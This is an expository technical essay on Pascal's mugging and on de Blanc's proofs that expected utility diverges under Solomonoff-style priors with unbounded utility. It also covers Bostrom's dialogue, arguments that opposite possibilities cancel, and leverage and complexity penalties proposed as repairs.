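# Pascal's Mugging and the Divergence of Expected Utility under Solomonoff-Style Priors

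## The mugger's offer and why a complexity penalty does not defeat it

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A stranger asks for a small sum and backs the request with an enormous promise or threat. The target thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. Yet if the target weighs outcomes by their probability in the usual way, the size of the claim can outweigh its improbability, and the calculation favours paying. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem after Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager on the existence of God. He had discussed a variant the year before with Nick Hay, Marcello Herreshoff and Peter de Blanc, and he put the problem to the blog's readers because he had no satisfactory answer.

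The difficulty comes from joining a standard rule for choosing to a standard rule for assigning probabilities.

### Expected utility and the complexity penalty

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility. Suppose buying a raffle ticket lowers utility by 1 and gives a one-in-a-hundred chance of a prize that adds 500. Buying it has an expected utility of 500/100 − 1 = 4 and not buying it has 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility buys it. If every further life saved counts for as much as the last, utility has no upper bound, and a big enough prize justifies buying the ticket at any probability of winning above zero.

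A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it sees evidence. One general way to construct a prior starts from computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million-digit string of alternating 0s and 1s has a low K, since a short program can store the pattern and a count. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K near one million, because no much shorter program will reproduce it.

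Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on this idea in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the rigorous form that Leonid Levin later gave it. If a universal machine, one that can run any program, receives random coin tosses as input, a particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^−n, so outputs with short programs appear most often. A Solomonoff-style prior therefore gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability of roughly 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. Each extra bit roughly halves that probability. This reduction is the complexity penalty, a numerical version of Occam's razor.

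Twenty extra bits of complexity reduce a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of 1,048,576. Ordinary evidence easily overcomes even this penalty, as Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out in *Pascal's Muggle*. Anyone who tosses a coin twenty times and notes the sequence ends up believing something that had a prior probability of about one in a million.

K also depends on the programming language. For any two fixed languages, the difference in K stays below a constant across all objects, but Sterkenburg stresses that for a single object, one can choose languages that make the difference as large as one likes. Any bit count for a mugger's story is therefore only illustrative.

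### Five dollars or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

Yudkowsky's scenario needs numbers that are enormous but easy to specify, and he took them from Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation. A single arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. A double arrow repeats the single-arrow operation, so 2↑↑4 is 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. A triple arrow repeats the double-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Writing that number out in ordinary digits would take far more material than the observable universe contains. Yet a program of a few lines defines it, and a few more characters give 3↑↑↑↑3.

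A stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. By "the Matrix" he means our world, which he claims is a computer simulation inside a larger world.

A complexity penalty seems well suited to dismissing the mugger's threat, which is short in English but long as a program. The program would have to specify an outer world with almost limitless computing power, the mugger's connection to it, and the state of mind that leads him to want five dollars. Yudkowsky accepts this. In *Pascal's Muggle* he compares the threat to the theory that Thor makes lightning, which is easy to describe in words but needs a longer program than Maxwell's equations do, because it must simulate a whole mind. The prior probability of the threat is therefore minute, but he argues in the 2007 post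 that it is nowhere near as small as 3↑↑↑↑3 is large. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would give a number that is, for any purpose, still 3↑↑↑↑3.

He traced the trouble to what the penalty measures. Program length takes no account of how long a program runs or how much memory it uses. The mugger's hypothesis has a part that describes the outer world and a part that names the number of victims, and a fourth arrow lengthens only the second part. If the arrow costs ten bits, the probability falls about a thousandfold while the number of victims rises from 3↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑3. (A charge for running time and memory, which Yudkowsky called a hack, is one of the repairs that people have proposed.)

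Several readers objected that no machine could physically hold so many people. Others replied in the comments that the mugger can threaten 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility without saying how he would cause it.

Most people would dismiss the mugger as a con man. Yudkowsky asked what would happen with an AI built on a bounded version of Solomonoff's method, which would calculate every probability and never ignore one for being small. The AI would have no instinct outside its code to tell it that the result was absurd. If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, a tiny probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths might outweigh everything else in its calculations, including the fate of the Earth. Yudkowsky himself was sure that paying was wrong, and would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not say what standard he was using. He may have been resisting an argument that anyone could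 use to extract money, or ignoring very small probabilities altogether, but neither guess gave him a rule he could program into a machine.

### How large the stakes must be

The problem does not require a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3, and *Pascal's Muggle* uses smaller ones, this time for a mugger who offers to save lives. The table assumes that the whole hypothesis takes 332 bits to specify, which gives it a prior probability of about 10^−100, and varies the number of lives. The last column gives the complexity at which the offer would be worth exactly one expected life.

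| Lives at stake | Expected lives at a probability of 10^−100 | Bits needed to bring the expectation to one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 (a quintillion) | 10^−82 | 60 |
| 10^100 (a googol) | about 1 | 332 |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | 10^(10^100 − 100) | about 3.3 × 10^100 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | indistinguishable from 3↑↑↑3 | about 1.6 times a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes |

An offer of a quintillion lives is too small to be tempting. An offer of a googol lives is worth one expected life, which would be a bargain for five dollars. But a sceptic can easily reply that a full account of the mugger's universe could well need forty more bits of complexity, which would reduce the expectation to about a trillionth of a life.

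That answer fails for a googolplex, because subtracting 100 from an exponent of 10^100 makes no noticeable difference. To restore the balance, the sceptic would have to hold that the mugger's story takes more than a googol bits to write down, a number Yudkowsky puts at a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. One commenter on the original post suggested that anyone who can imagine 3↑↑↑↑3 victims can also imagine a probability of one in 3↑↑↑↑3. But an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior has to calculate the probability from program length, and the program for the mugger's story is short.

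Whether the penalty cancels the stakes depends on how a description uses its bits. If n bits spell out a number digit by digit, they reach about 2^n, and the penalty of 2^−n cancels this. If they spell out an exponent, they reach about 2^(2^n). With ten bits, the penalty is then a factor of 1,024, while the stakes are about 2^1024. This is the reason for Yudkowsky's rule that it takes at least two exponentiations to outgrow a penalty that is a single exponential.

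The rule is slightly too strong as a statement about limits, because stakes of 4^n also outgrow a penalty of 2^−n. But a sceptic can still offset such stakes with a believable claim about complexity, because 10^200 lives require only 665 bits, twice as many as a googol lives. When the stakes grow doubly exponentially, the number of bits the sceptic needs grows exponentially and soon becomes too large to believe.

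### The wager, Bostrom's dialogue and the loose use of the name

Pascal's wager depends on an infinite reward. Any positive probability of infinite utility, however small, yields infinite expected utility. Yudkowsky thought this version was easy to dismiss because there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and one can argue that the infinite utilities on each side cancel, since they are supposedly all the same size. In the mugging, every quantity is finite, so the size of each probability affects the expected utility.

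Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) brought the problem into a philosophy journal as a three-page dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and asks how probable it is that he has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal answers one in ten quadrillion. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange, for an expected gain of nearly 100 happy days. Pascal has an unbounded utility function and rejects both risk aversion and discounting of the future, so he finds no error in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

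Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", a feature the dialogue shares with Yudkowsky's scenario, but the dialogue contains no universal prior. Pascal picks his probability by feel before he hears the offer. Yudkowsky answered that he would happily put the chance that a random stranger is a "Matrix Lord" below one in 10^18, and that a quintillion is too small to illustrate the problem he had in mind. A penalty of 332 bits reduces the expected value of Bostrom's offer to 10^−82 of a happy day. But a mugger who can deliver any finite amount can raise his offer, so Pascal needs a rule for how far his credence should fall as the promise grows. The complexity penalty is one such rule, but it is too small to offset a promise as large as a googolplex.

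People also began to use the name "Pascal's Mugging" for almost any high-stakes appeal, especially charitable ones, sometimes without asking whether the probability was low. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky wrote that this was enough to make him regret inventing the term. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), a later post on the problem, sets the loose usage aside in its opening lines. This makes sense numerically because the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, and a 266-bit penalty offsets a number that large. Whether a project might affect humanity's long-term future is then a question about evidence, which people can debate without dealing with numbers as large as a googolplex.

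### Whether opposite possibilities cancel

Many readers of the 2007 post first objected that the mugger might kill his victims if he gets the money and spare them if he does not. One commenter observed that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all anyone knows, cause or prevent vast suffering in the world outside the simulation. People ignore these possibilities when they type because the two seem to balance, and the same reasoning suggests that the possibilities balance for the mugger too.

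Yudkowsky had anticipated this. Unless the opposing probabilities cancel exactly, even a tiny difference between them will dominate the decision. Suppose that "he kills them if I refuse" takes 332 bits to specify and "he kills them if I pay" takes 333. The second is then half as probable as the first, so it cancels only half of the expected deaths from refusing, and the remainder is still enormous. Even a difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, according to a reply in the comments, still comes to 3↑↑↑↑3 for any practical purpose when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. The problem remains if the difference favours refusal. The agent would keep its five dollars, but a remote fantasy would still determine its choice, and the next fantasy might lead it to pay.

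*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) gives the fullest defence of cancellation, in a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue. A stranger asks Pascal to imagine a second visitor from the Seventh Dimension, who gives him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he turned the mugger down. The stranger argues that for every remote reward that might follow from paying, an equally probable and equally large one might follow from refusing. The mugger's trick is to draw attention only to the rewards for paying.

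Hiller and Hasan deny that the mugger's word counts in favor of his offer. They argue that a being with such powers would hardly bother with a wallet. Someone without powers is more likely to ask for one, so by Bayes' theorem the request lowers the probability that the powers are real. This seems right, but Pascal's decision depends on how the chance of the reward if he pays compares with the chance if he refuses. A lower probability of magic powers reduces both chances without making them equal.

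They argue that the totals are equal because Pascal has no reason to rate one set of remote rewards above the other. Their stranger concedes that if the totals did differ, perhaps Pascal should take the offer. Treating the totals as equal is reasonable for a person who can set his own probabilities by symmetry, but the agent in Yudkowsky's problem cannot do this because its probabilities follow from the lengths of programs. The programs for "reward if he pays" and "reward if he refuses" are different, and nothing in the definition of the prior makes their combined weights match to a googolplex decimal places.

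### From one hypothesis to an endless series

The problem arises even without a mugger. An agent that gives every computable hypothesis some probability already gives some to the hypothesis that its next action decides the fate of 3↑↑4 people, whether or not anyone has threatened them. It also gives some to the same hypothesis with 3↑↑5 people, and so on for ever larger numbers. Each larger number after the arrows takes only a few more bits to specify. The number 3↑↑4 has about 3.6 trillion digits, and a penalty of 332 bits removes only about a hundred of them. The number of digits in 3↑↑5 is itself a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he had not made this problem clear at first, and that it is worse than losing five dollars. Each remote possibility that dominates the decision is outweighed by a more remote one, and the expected utility sum never converges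 to a finite value.

Prediction with the same prior does not have this problem. A hypothesis can assign an observation a probability of at most 1, so it contributes no more to the forecast than its own weight, and the weights have a finite sum. A bounded utility function would limit the terms of an expected utility in the same way. Without a bound, utilities can grow faster than the weights shrink, and the expected utilities of paying and refusing may both be undefined, which would leave the agent unable to compare the two actions.

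Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, under a broad class of Solomonoff-style priors, no untried action has a finite expected utility if the utility function is unbounded and computable. The problem therefore extends beyond one family of hypotheses and a few unusual actions, and a harsher complexity penalty does not remove it if the resulting prior is still in that class.

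## De Blanc's proof that expected utility diverges

De Blanc reduces the agent's situation to natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). An action is a number that the agent feeds into an unknown function h, which represents the environment, and the outcome is the number that h returns. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and remembers the results. It now considers an input k that it has never tried. A hypothesis is a function f that might turn out to be h, so the expected utility of k is the sum of p(f) × U(f(k)) over all hypotheses, where p is the agent's probability and U its utility function. De Blanc proves that this sum does not converge under four conditions:

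1. The environment is a fixed function from natural numbers to natural numbers.
2. Every computable function that fits the agent's data has a positive probability. The agent may consider uncomputable functions as well.
3. The probabilities have a computable floor. Given the number of any program in a standard list of all programs, a fixed procedure returns a positive number no larger than the probability of the hypothesis that the program computes.
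4. The size of U, ignoring its sign, is everywhere at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

An unbounded computable utility function always meets the last condition, because it can serve as its own lower bound. Ignoring the sign means threats count as well as promises. Bounded utilities always have finite expectations, so a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

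### Why a 2^−K prior has a computable floor

No program can compute K for every object, so the 2^−K prior is not computable, but it has a computable lower bound. One can specify program number n by writing n in binary, which takes about log n bits (logarithms here are to base 2), and marking where the number ends. The survey *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) does this by writing each digit twice and then adding 01, which gives K(n) ≤ 2 log n + c for some constant c. The hypothesis that program n computes therefore has a probability of at least 2^−c/n², up to a constant factor.

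A short argument shows that expected utility diverges under this prior. For each n, consider the hypothesis that every untried input leads to the first outcome whose utility has absolute value at least n³. Its program is some fixed text plus the number n, so its probability is at least a constant divided by n². Its term in the sum therefore has absolute value at least a constant times n, so the terms grow without limit.

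De Blanc's proof also covers priors that penalize complexity much more heavily. Suppose the agent lists all programs in order of length and gives program i a weight of 2^−i. A 20-bit program is more than a million places down the list, so its weight is below 2^−1,000,000, compared with about 2^−20 under a 2^−K prior. Stakes of n³ no longer grow fast enough to make expected utility diverge. But 2^−i is easy to compute, so the prior has a computable lower bound and the theorem still applies.

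### A function that outgrows every computable one

The proof needs stakes that can overtake any computable penalty. De Blanc gets them from a function B, where B(x) is the largest number returned by any program numbered up to x that halts on the input k. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

The key lemma is that for any computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x. Suppose this were false for some f. B would then exceed f at only finitely many points, so adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 lets a program use its own number in the list, so some program, number m, ignores its input and returns F(m). B(m) is the largest output among programs up to and including m, so it is at least F(m). This contradicts the assumption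 that F is greater than B everywhere.

### From fast-growing programs to a divergent sum

The programs that produce these large numbers may contradict the data, so De Blanc turns each program n into a new program, G(n), that can serve as a hypothesis about the environment. On an input that the agent has tried, G(n) returns the known result. On any other input, it runs program n on k and then searches for the first outcome whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the number that program n returned. The search succeeds because the computable function beneath U is unbounded. If program n stops, G(n) therefore computes a function that fits all the data, and the agent must give that function a probability at or above the floor.

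Let q(x) be the largest value of 1 divided by the floor for G(y), over all y up to x, rounded up to a whole number. The function q is computable, so by the lemma B(x) is greater than q(x) for infinitely many x. At each such x, some program u, numbered no higher than x, returned B(x). The hypothesis G(u) gives k a utility of at least B(x) in size and has a probability of at least 1/q(x). Its term in the sum therefore satisfies

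|p × U| ≥ B(x)/q(x) > 1.

B grows without limit, so these terms come from infinitely many hypotheses. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge.

The published proof has a small gap. De Blanc writes that every G(n) is a hypothesis that fits the data, but this is false if program n never stops on k. To fix this, either the floor must be positive even for programs that never stop, or q must skip any program for which the floor is not positive. Neither change affects the result, because program u did stop.

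The recursion theorem also lets us read the proof as a mugging. A mugger who knows the agent's floor can calculate the lowest probability the agent could give his story and promise a reward larger than 1 divided by that probability. If the agent switches to a prior with a lower floor that is still computable, the mugger repeats the calculation and promises a larger reward.

Some infinite sums converge in one order but not in another. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility*, a forum post, gives an example in which the outcomes have probabilities 2^−n and utilities (−2)^n/n. The sum is −1 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which equals −ln 2, but taking four positive terms for each negative one gives 0. De Blanc's sum does not converge in any order, because the running total keeps changing by 1 or more.

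The result covers every untried action, including refusing to pay, because k can be any untried input. More data does not remove the divergence, because any finite record of past inputs is consistent with hypotheses that differ on the next input.

With a small change to G(n), the proof also covers an agent that first subtracts the utilities of two actions under each hypothesis and then adds up the differences. The original G(n) returns the same outcome for every untried input, so it gives no reason to prefer one action to another. The modified G(n) returns the extreme outcome only for k, and some fixed, ordinary outcome for every other untried input. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and infinitely many of the differences have a size of 1 or more.

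### An agent that acts over time

In the 2007 model the environment never changes, so an input the agent has already tried has a known, finite utility. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) drops this assumption. In each cycle the agent sends an action and receives a perception, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that picks each action based on the history so far. The agent's utility function assigns a number to the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

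A program can read only a finite part of such a sequence, so de Blanc states his condition in terms of finite beginnings. Utility is computably unbounded above if a program can compute, for some of these beginnings, a lower bound on the utility of every sequence that starts that way, and these lower bounds have no upper limit. The expected utility of any policy is then undefined or +∞. If utility is computably unbounded below, the expectation is undefined or −∞, and if both conditions hold, it is undefined. An expected utility of +∞ is no more useful to the agent than an undefined one, because all policies with that value tie.

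The proof likewise searches for a sequence of perceptions whose beginning guarantees a utility above the required level. The program that certifies this may run forever on some beginnings, so the search runs it on all of them in turn, for more and more steps, until it certifies one. De Blanc then constructs an environment that reproduces the agent's past perceptions, ignores its actions and delivers the certified sequence. This environment assigns probability 1 to everything the agent has seen, so by Bayes' theorem the evidence cannot lower its probability.

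Discounting the future does not restore convergence by itself, because even if the agent halves a reward's value for each cycle of delay, a larger reward can make up for any fixed delay. Discounting does work when each cycle's reward also has a fixed limit, because total utility is then bounded. Rewards are limited in this way for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward under a Solomonoff-style prior. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give AIXI a wider choice of utility functions, but they require the functions to be continuous, which in their setting implies that utility is bounded.

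### Utility over perceptions or over the world

De Blanc calls defining utility over perceptions perhaps the paper's "most philosophically questionable assumption", and compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. The 2009 theorem does not apply if utility depends on the world and not only on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc says that the result will then depend on the utility function, and that someone may be able to extend the argument. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* warns that people sometimes misread his work as covering every unbounded utility function over outcomes.

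For at least one natural utility function of this kind, the sum still diverges under a 2^−K prior. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, a set of unfinished notes, supposes that the universe is a computer program and that utility is proportional to the number of happy lives in it. A program can contain the agent's entire past experience as stored data, compute m↑↑↑m, and then simulate a long happy life that many times. Apart from a very large constant, the program's length depends only on the number of bits needed to specify m. In the notes, its probability is a constant divided by m. A more careful code might change the divisor to m², but m↑↑↑m grows faster than either.

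The agent never perceives these lives, so the divergence does not depend on defining utility over perceptions. The argument requires that simulated lives count and that repeated copies of a life count in full. The notes also describe a more general program that searches for universes of high utility, and an unsolved problem with it. The search would need a way to prove that a universe is good without simulating it, since the simulations might themselves contain suffering.

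### Utility that no program can compute

De Blanc also suggests an uncomputable utility function, in which the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. This utility is unbounded, but no program can certify arbitrarily high values of it. If one could, a short program could search for a sequence certified to have a complexity above a billion bits and print it. That short program would itself describe the sequence, so the sequence's complexity would be far below a billion bits. The theorem therefore does not apply. De Blanc states, without giving a calculation, that every policy then has finite expected utility, but whether this is true depends on the prior.

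He is right about the same paper's example prior, which gives program i a weight of 2^−i. When an agent with a computable policy meets environment i, a program can reproduce all the agent's perceptions from i and some fixed text. The perceptions' complexity is thus at most 2 log i + c, and the expected utility is at most a constant times the sum of 2^−i × (2 log i + c) over all i. This sum converges, since 2^−i shrinks far faster than log i grows.

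Under a 2^−K prior, the sum diverges. For each n, consider an environment that reproduces the past, then sends the number n in some simple code, and then sends zeros forever, whatever the agent does. The environment and the resulting sequence both have a complexity within a constant of K(n). The environment's contribution to expected utility is therefore K(n) × 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. A more economical way of marking the end of a number gives the bound K(n) ≤ log n + 2 log log n + c, which Hutter lists in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Since x × 2^−x falls as x rises beyond about 1.44, replacing K(n) by this upper bound can only reduce the product once n is large:

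K(n) × 2^−K(n) ≥ (log n + 2 log log n + c) × 2^−(log n + 2 log log n + c)

≥ 2^−c × log n / (n × (log n)²)

= 2^−c / (n log n).

The sum of 1/(n log n) diverges because its terms shrink towards zero too slowly. There are 2^j terms from n = 2^j up to n = 2^(j+1) − 1, and each is at least 1/(2^(j+1) × (j + 1)), so together they add at least 1/(2(j + 1)). Adding these groups gives at least half of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. Every policy therefore has an expected utility of +∞.

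Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved the underlying result differently, by showing that the sum of K(s) × 2^−K(s) over all finite strings s diverges. The sum still diverges if the factor K(s) is replaced with a much slower-growing function of it, such as its logarithm rounded down, so reducing the utilities in de Blanc's example in this way does not make expected utility converge.

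Some unbounded utility functions have finite expectations under a 2^−K prior. One can be built in the 2007 model by listing the possible actions in order and, for each j, choosing a new outcome that each of the first j actions leads to with a probability below 4^−j. This outcome gets a utility of j, and all outcomes not chosen get 0. Such an outcome always exists, because the probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to no more than 1 and so must become arbitrarily small. The expected utility of any action is then finite, since the sum of j × 4^−j converges. But it is hard to see this function as a description of what anyone wants, because it gives almost every outcome a utility of 0 and the theorem implies that no program can compute it.

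### A failed counterexample and smaller hypothesis spaces

*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to show that an unbounded utility function could have a finite expectation. It sets U(n) = n and uses hypotheses f₁, f₂ and so on, where f_i(k) = (2(1 − 1/2^k))^i, which is always below 2^i. Each f_i has probability 3/4^i, and these probabilities sum to 1. The expected utility of any action is then at most the sum of 3 · 2^i/4^i, which is 3.

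The arithmetic is correct, but the post picks its own set of hypotheses, while the theorem requires the agent to consider every computable function that fits the data. A commenter pointed out a missing function, which fits the data because it matches f₄ on every input tried so far, but differs from f₄ on all other inputs. The post's author accepted the correction and added a note that the counterexample does not work.

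Another commenter observed that it would work if the agent could give zero probability to hypotheses whose only support is that no one has ruled them out. His example was the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. De Blanc also lists a smaller hypothesis space as one way to avoid the divergence. But no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the agent could never learn that an excluded hypothesis was true.

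Shortening the list of hypotheses is also not enough to make expected utility converge if the agent keeps the 2^−K weights. A program for f_i needs only some fixed text and the number i, so a 2^−K prior gives f_i a probability of at least a constant divided by i². For every action k ≥ 2, the utility under f_i is at least 1.5^i, so the sum diverges even over the post's own hypotheses. The post's answer is finite because its weights fall as fast as 4^−i.

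One reader proposed keeping all the hypotheses and making hypothesis n's probability proportional to 2^−n divided by its utility. Each term would then be proportional to 2^−n, so the sum would converge. This prior has no computable floor, because the utility of hypothesis n depends on what program n returns, and program n may never stop. For this reason, a commenter thought it easy to "oversell" the theorem. He thought the divergence arose only from having to compute a number for every program without knowing whether the program is a meaningful hypothesis.

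The objection has some force against the theorem as a claim about priors in general, but it doesn't help an agent that uses a 2^−K prior, because that prior already implies a floor of a constant divided by n². To avoid divergence, the agent has to let probability fall with the stakes as well as with program length. A leverage penalty does this by cutting a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of other people the agent would be uniquely placed to affect if the hypothesis were true.

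## Repairs that lower the probability of high stakes

One way to make probability fall as the stakes rise is to penalise a hypothesis for the computing time it needs as well as for its length. Suppose a program of n bits that runs for t steps gets a weight of 2^−n/t. Simulating N people takes at least N steps, so a threat to N simulated people has a weight of at most 2^−n/N. Multiplying this weight by the number of victims gives at most 2^−n, and these terms have a finite sum. But this works only if high-utility outcomes take a long time to compute. A short program can print the number m almost at once, and a utility function can give outcome m a value of 2^(2^m), which grows far faster than the penalty.

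In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky accepted that a penalty on time or memory would stop the mugger, but he doubted that explanations needing more of either are less likely to be true. A painted backdrop with points of light takes less memory than real galaxies, and a rough simulation of one mind takes exponentially less computation than quantum physics. With the known general methods, each extra particle at least doubles the number of steps an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum system exactly, which adds at least one bit of penalty. A roomful of air contains about 10^27 molecules, while a century of sensory data at a megabit per second comes to about 3 × 10^15 bits, so a lifetime of evidence could not overcome the penalty against the air being real.

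### Why few people can decide the fate of many

In the comments on the 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a different link between stakes and probability. According to the essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, he proposed assuming that a random person's claims about his own powers have little correlation with states of the world in which many people are hurt. Yudkowsky saw that a counting argument supports this. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's lives.

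Suppose that m people each decide the fate of N others, and that nobody's fate depends on more than one of them. The universe then contains at least mN people, so the deciders make up at most 1/N of the population. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an event and up to ten such events to settle a person's fate. The limit rises to 100/N, which makes no practical difference when N is 3↑↑↑3.

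The leverage penalty lowers the probability that the agent can affect many people, without lowering the probability that many people exist. If a program of K bits describes a universe of N people, one of whom decides the fate of the rest, the universe keeps its weight of 2^−K. The agent divides that weight equally among the N people it might be, so the hypothesis that it is the decider gets (2^−K)/N.

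A Solomonoff-style prior does not produce Hanson's 1/N penalty by itself. Picking out an arbitrary person among N takes about log N bits, which would give the same factor, but "the person the mugger is talking to" is a short description however many people exist. One commenter in 2007 imagined a mugger who promises that all his victims will know they are victims, so the target can be sure of not being one. The commenter concluded that an agent would have to modify or abandon Solomonoff's method to apply Hanson's idea.

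The counting argument also requires a finite universe. With infinitely many people, everyone can decide the fate of N others without overlap, because there are always more people to assign. Yudkowsky suspected that infinity caused the problem in such cases. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that scientists have repeatedly proposed infinite universes, and that a theory of rationality should not depend on what cosmologists currently believe.

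### What the penalty has to count

Another reader replaced the human victims with an even larger number of pigs on a factory farm outside our world. If the penalty counts only people, the pigs add to the stakes without lowering the probability. Yudkowsky's later version avoids this by counting nodes in a causal graph, meaning any elements of the world that affect one another, so pigs count and so do the moments of a single life. Counting moments deals with a mugger who promises his target 3↑↑↑3 happy years, because almost all of those moments come after the decision. The repair still requires that the utility at stake never exceed some fixed multiple of the number of nodes.

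An early comment on *Pascal's Muggle* describes an offer that seems to avoid the penalty. A "Matrix Lord" simulates a long series of civilisations like ours and approaches a few people in each. For five dollars, he will keep one dust speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If he approaches one person in a billion, receiving the offer is not especially improbable, yet every refusal causes a googolplex dust specks.

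These numbers are inconsistent, however. A typical simulation would have to contain about a googolplex specks, one for each earlier refusal. A civilisation of ordinary size could not hold that many, and in one that could, the people the mugger approached would be far rarer than one in a billion.

### Combining leverage with complexity

A leverage penalty alone does not make expected utility converge. If the probability of saving N lives is exactly 1/N, every offer is worth one expected life. Yudkowsky imagines a target who bargains the mugger down from five dollars to a penny for 3↑↑↑3/500 lives, which is still worth one expected life. The agent must also consider saving 3↑↑↑3 lives, 3↑↑↑3 + 1 lives, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the total is infinite.

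With both penalties, a hypothesis that puts N lives at stake contributes at most

(2^−K/N) × N = 2^−K

expected lives. The sum of 2^−K over all hypotheses is at most 1, so before the agent has any evidence, all of them together contribute no more than one expected life. Evidence can raise this total, because updating divides the weights by the probability of the evidence, but the total stays finite. A mugger whose story takes 332 bits can offer at most about 10^−100 of an expected life, whatever number he names.

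This prior gives every hypothesis with finite stakes a positive probability, and de Blanc's theorem does not apply to it because it has no positive computable lower bound. If a program stops and returns a number N, the hypothesis that the agent alone decides the fate of N people has probability at most 1/N. If some procedure could compute a positive lower bound for every such hypothesis, dividing 1 by that bound would give a computable upper limit on N. De Blanc's lemma rules this out, because the largest numbers that programs return outgrow every computable limit. The agent can still approximate its prior from below by giving each hypothesis no weight until its program stops and returns N.

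*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that probability should fall in inverse proportion to the reward, and no faster. With a steeper penalty, an agent might refuse a large reward for $20 but accept 2,000 separate offers of a two-thousandth of that reward for a penny each. These choices are inconsistent if the mugger will honour either all of the offers or none. But an agent that recognised the 2,000 offers as one deal could avoid the inconsistency, so the argument does not rule out every steeper penalty.

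### A hole in the sky

In the Harry Potter novels, a Muggle is a person without magic. The title of Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Muggle" refers to an agent whose prior is so low that no display of magic could change its mind.

In his story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the target puts the chance of this at one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes, a gap opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream. The target concedes that the mugger may be a Matrix Lord, but still refuses to believe that paying him would save a googolplex people.

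The refusal follows from the size of the prior. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To bring odds of one in a googolplex up to even, the target needs a likelihood ratio of a googolplex, or about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky says that a century of experience could provide a ratio of at most 10^(10^26), assuming a megabit per second and an error rate of at least one in a trillion for each bit. (Those assumptions give a smaller maximum, about 10^(4 × 10^16).) Long before the evidence became strong enough, a chance rearrangement of the target's neurons would be a more likely explanation for the experience.

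The same prior interferes with science. Suppose a colleague at the physics institute where the target works shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, who will never exist if present-day humans destroy themselves. The prior therefore leads the target to reject the equations despite the data.

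Hanson's version of the penalty does not require this, since it lowers only the probability of holding a special position. The physicist could accept the equations and conclude that the googolplex people will never exist, or that he lives in a later simulation of early Earth. But this is hardly more comfortable, because, as a 2007 commenter noted, such an agent would have to accept Brandon Carter's Doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that relatively few people will come after us. Stronger evidence that physics allows an enormous future would make the physicist more confident that his own choices cannot affect one.

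### Why Earth is different

With smaller numbers, ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the matter within humanity's reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the 10^11 or so humans who have ever lived, none of whom lived much longer than a century. After his allowance for shared influence, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^−68, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome.

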